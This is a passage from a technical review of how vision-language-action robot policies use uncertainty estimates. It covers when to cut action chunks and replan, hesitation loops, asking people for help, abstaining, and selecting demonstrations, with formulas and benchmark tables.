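A robot can also execute less of each chunk. In *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample 20 chunks, compute the entropy of each future action across them, and cut the chunk where the average entropy rises most sharply. On a real arm, this method succeeded in 49 of 60 trials, compared with 40 when the robot always executed 16 actions. In simulated kitchens, it succeeded in 62.0% of rollouts, compared with 59.7% for a fixed length of 16 actions and 61.2% for eight. Much of the simulated gain could therefore have come from choosing a better fixed length.

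Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, get a similar profile from a single chunk. Their method, DUAC, uses the slope J from LM-X's propagation rule. An identity equivalent to Rao and colleagues' gives the variance of the actions that could still result from a partly generated action x:

Var(a | x) = ((1 − τ)² / τ) × (1 + (1 − τ)J)

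If only one action is possible, all nearby paths lead to it. J is then −1/(1 − τ), which makes the variance zero. A less negative J means the paths converge less and the final action is less certain.

For an action made up of D numbers, the method adds up their variances:

Uᵢ = ((1 − τ)² / τ) × (D + (1 − τ) × divergence)

The divergence is the sum of the D diagonal slopes. Ben-Ami and colleagues estimate it at τ = 0.9 with 40 rounds of Hutchinson's coin-toss method.

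Measuring so late in the generation removes most of the harmless variety, because the path is usually already heading for one grip. It also shrinks other differences. If demonstrators' actions follow a bell curve, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by 25 but raises the score only from 0.0055 to 0.012.

DUAC cuts the chunk with the same rule as Liang and colleagues. Suppose the scores for six actions are as follows.

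| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The average rises most between the fourth and fifth actions, so the robot executes four and replans. If all six scores were ten times as high, it would still execute four. The rule depends on where uncertainty rises within a chunk, so it won't make the robot replan sooner when the whole chunk is uncertain. But it would still work if every variance were too small by the same factor. LM-X already computes a variance for every number in its chunks, so it could probably use this rule with little extra computation.

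Ben-Ami and colleagues compared the methods using π₀.₅. The fixed length was 25 actions for RoboCasa and ten for the others.

| Method | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | LIBERO-Plus | RoboCasa | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 47.2% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 68 ms |
| Entropy of 20 chunks | 48.7% | 84.6% | 47.1% | 583 ms |
| DUAC | 49.2% | 85.1% | 52.3% | 204 ms |

DUAC beat a fixed length by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The entropy method did worse than a fixed length on RoboCasa, and both adaptive methods did worse when the robot started from an unusual pose.

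The entropy method's weakness was clearest on a task with double doors, where it replanned more often than DUAC and succeeded in 36% of rollouts, compared with DUAC's 62%. The entropy may have been high there because the robot could start with either door. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) also warns that ambiguity about the action does not imply risk. Its method predicts what would happen after each sampled chunk and cuts the chunk at the point where the predicted outcomes start to diverge faster.

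Another option is a plain variance threshold. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) tested a rule that samples four action chunks and executes their average until the first action whose variance across the chunks is too high. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and with one setting the robot succeeded in only 68.9% of rollouts on LIBERO-10. Averaging may also have contributed to the failures, because the average of two different grips can fall between them.

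### When the response causes the hesitation

Replanning whenever variance rises could make a robot hesitate more. Suppose the arm is equally far from two grips and picks one at random with each new chunk, until it has made a net 30 actions of progress towards one of them. If it executes k actions per chunk, its progress is a random walk that takes (30/k)² chunks on average, or 900/k actions, so the arm takes longer when it replans more often.

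| Actions executed per chunk | Average time to commit, at 30 actions per second |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second |
| 10 | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 15 seconds |

While the arm wavers, the policy has not settled on a grip, so its uncertainty may stay high and trigger more replanning. The example exaggerates this delay, because real policies usually start to favour the nearer grip sooner.

Very frequent replanning lowers success. In Liang and colleagues' simulated kitchens, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 61.2% of rollouts when it executed eight actions from each chunk before replanning, 56.2% with four and 47.0% with two. They attribute such losses to jumps between options and jerky motion. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) also warns that replanning after every small motion can make behaviour hesitant. *The Irrational Machine* describes the same problem in route planners, where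 tiny changes in cost keep altering the first few steps of the route and the robot repeatedly stops and starts.

Slowing down could have a similar effect. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) describes a robot that moves faster when successive predictions agree and slower when they don't. But *FreeSpeed* (2026) found that slower execution can reduce success, partly because the robot sees images spaced more closely along its path than in training. If this raises the variance, the robot will slow down further.

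None of these studies measured the full loop, in which uncertainty triggers a response that causes more hesitation and then more uncertainty. Hung and colleagues came closest. Their robot often got stuck because, after backing up, it became uncertain at the same place and backed up again, but they did not count how often this happened. They largely solved the problem by doubling the minimum time between recoveries after each one. Landeg and Tambe block further retreats for a set number of steps after each one and allow at most three per rollout in their main tests. DUAC and the entropy method set a minimum number of actions to execute.

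LM-X's gradient alarm might also help, because it clears once the variance stops rising. But if every new chunk makes the variance fall and then rise again, the alarm will keep going off.

A robot can also break the loop by replacing its plan instead of redrawing it at random. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot that switches to its next-best plan when the variance within a chunk is high. This raised success at packing an unfamiliar drawer from 67.5% to 74.0%, but the variance threshold had to be tuned by hand for each task.

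### Asking a person

Some uncertainty comes from the person's instruction rather than the robot's movements. A robot using UF-RNN can push a door to find out how it opens, but it can't work out which of two baskets a person meant by the same method.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses policy steering, in which the policy proposes action sequences, here ten, and a second model chooses among them. A world model predicts what the cameras would see after each sequence. One vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, and another assigns a probability to each description and to "none of the above". Sequences with the same outcome count as one option, so having two good ways to grip a piece of bread doesn't add uncertainty.

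A conformal threshold then determines which options remain. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for the left basket, 0.40 for the right one and 0.15 for "none of the above", and the threshold is 0.2. Both baskets remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If only one basket remained, it would act without asking. If only "none of the above" remained, it would ask a person to take over and show the correct movement. The robot later learns from these corrections.

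The table shows success on two real tasks, with 20 trials per entry.

| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous instruction | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Steering without questions | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Steering with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| After also learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

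Asking questions helped most when instructions were ambiguous, but each 15-point gain amounts to only three more successful trials. In simulation, success rose from 25% to 55% with ambiguous instructions and fell by one trial with clear ones.

The robot also needed less help with this method than with one that called a person whenever several policies disagreed about the action. People intervened in 6% of the steps instead of 16% with the cup, and in 5% instead of 26% with the block. Yuan and colleagues argue that variance in the actions leads to unnecessary requests for help, because different actions can all work. They count a question as one step of intervention, which probably understates the burden of interrupting someone. The conformal guarantee assumes that the world model predicts the outcomes correctly and the VLM describes them correctly.

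### Thinking longer, or refusing to start

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) gives the robot three choices before it moves. The system measures how far the first image and the instruction are from familiar examples, and a small network uses this distance to choose. If the robot "thinks", its VLM describes the scene and the steps needed, and adds this text to the instruction. The system then measures the distance again and either acts or abstains.

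In 1,440 simulated episodes with two policies, this added 71 successes. The robot abstained 682 times, and 641 of these decisions prevented a failure. The other 41 were unnecessary.

On a real arm, successes in familiar scenes rose from 27 to 29 out of 30 attempts. With unfamiliar distracting objects, they rose from 11 to 15 out of 30. The robot succeeded in all 15 of those attempts where it acted and refused the other 15, four of them unnecessarily. Refusing can't raise the success rate, so these gains probably came from thinking, or from chance.

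The check delays the first movement by 0.52 seconds, or 1.61 seconds if the robot thinks first. It runs only once, before the robot starts, so it can't respond if the bread slips halfway through the task.

### How much warning is enough?

LM-X's average warning of about a second and a half is enough for some of these responses but too short for others.

| Response | Approximate time needed |
|---|---|
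| Stopping an arm that moves at 25 cm per second and slows by 1 m/s² | 0.25 seconds |
| Computing a new chunk with π₀.₅ | 0.07 to 0.58 seconds |
| Thinking, as in Izzo and colleagues' system | 1.6 seconds |
| Retreating 50 to 150 steps at 20 steps per second | 2.5 to 7.5 seconds |
| Getting a person to look, understand and take control | probably several seconds |

Replanning can take longer than the table suggests if the robot first finishes its current chunk. Finishing a chunk of 30 actions at 30 per second could use up a full second of the warning. The 1.54-second warning time is also an average, so some warnings were probably much shorter.

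If stopping is safe, the robot can stop first and take as long as it needs to replan or wait for help. The warning then only has to come early enough for the arm to stop. A gripper holding bread can usually wait, but an arm tilting a full jug may spill more if it freezes. For such tasks, engineers would need to define a safe movement in advance, such as turning the jug upright, and the warning would have to come early enough for the robot to complete it.

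### Recording better demonstrations

A warning that comes too late to save one attempt can still improve later ones. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues use velocity-field disagreement, their measure of how much separately trained policies differ, to choose which demonstrations to record. Their method, SAVE, computes the disagreement for a set of possible starting scenes and averages it for each task. It then selects tasks at random, with probabilities proportional to

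(average uncertainty)ᶜ

where c controls how strongly it favours uncertain tasks. If three tasks have average uncertainties of 1, 2 and 4, setting c = 1 gives them 14%, 29% and 57% of the demonstrations on average. With c = 2, the shares are 5%, 19% and 76%. For each selected task, a person demonstrates the most uncertain starting scene. The policies then train on a mixture of old and new demonstrations, and the process repeats.

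Always choosing the most uncertain scene overall could do harm, because a few unusual scenes might take up most of the demonstrations. Averaging by task and selecting at random reduce this risk.

SAVE reached an average success of 47% after 150 new demonstrations on real-robot tasks that involved placing a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. The strongest alternative reached 39%. Both figures include credit for partly completed tasks. On LIBERO's long tasks, choosing tasks by uncertainty added 11.1 points compared with choosing them evenly, and choosing starting scenes by uncertainty added 3.4 points compared with choosing them at random.

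SAVE uses only the first image, so it can miss a task that looks simple but involves difficult contact later. It also does not account for how demonstrations of one task might help with another.

LM-X's variance would probably be less suitable for this purpose. The part from legitimate variety would stay high however many demonstrations people added, so the method would keep prompting them for more.
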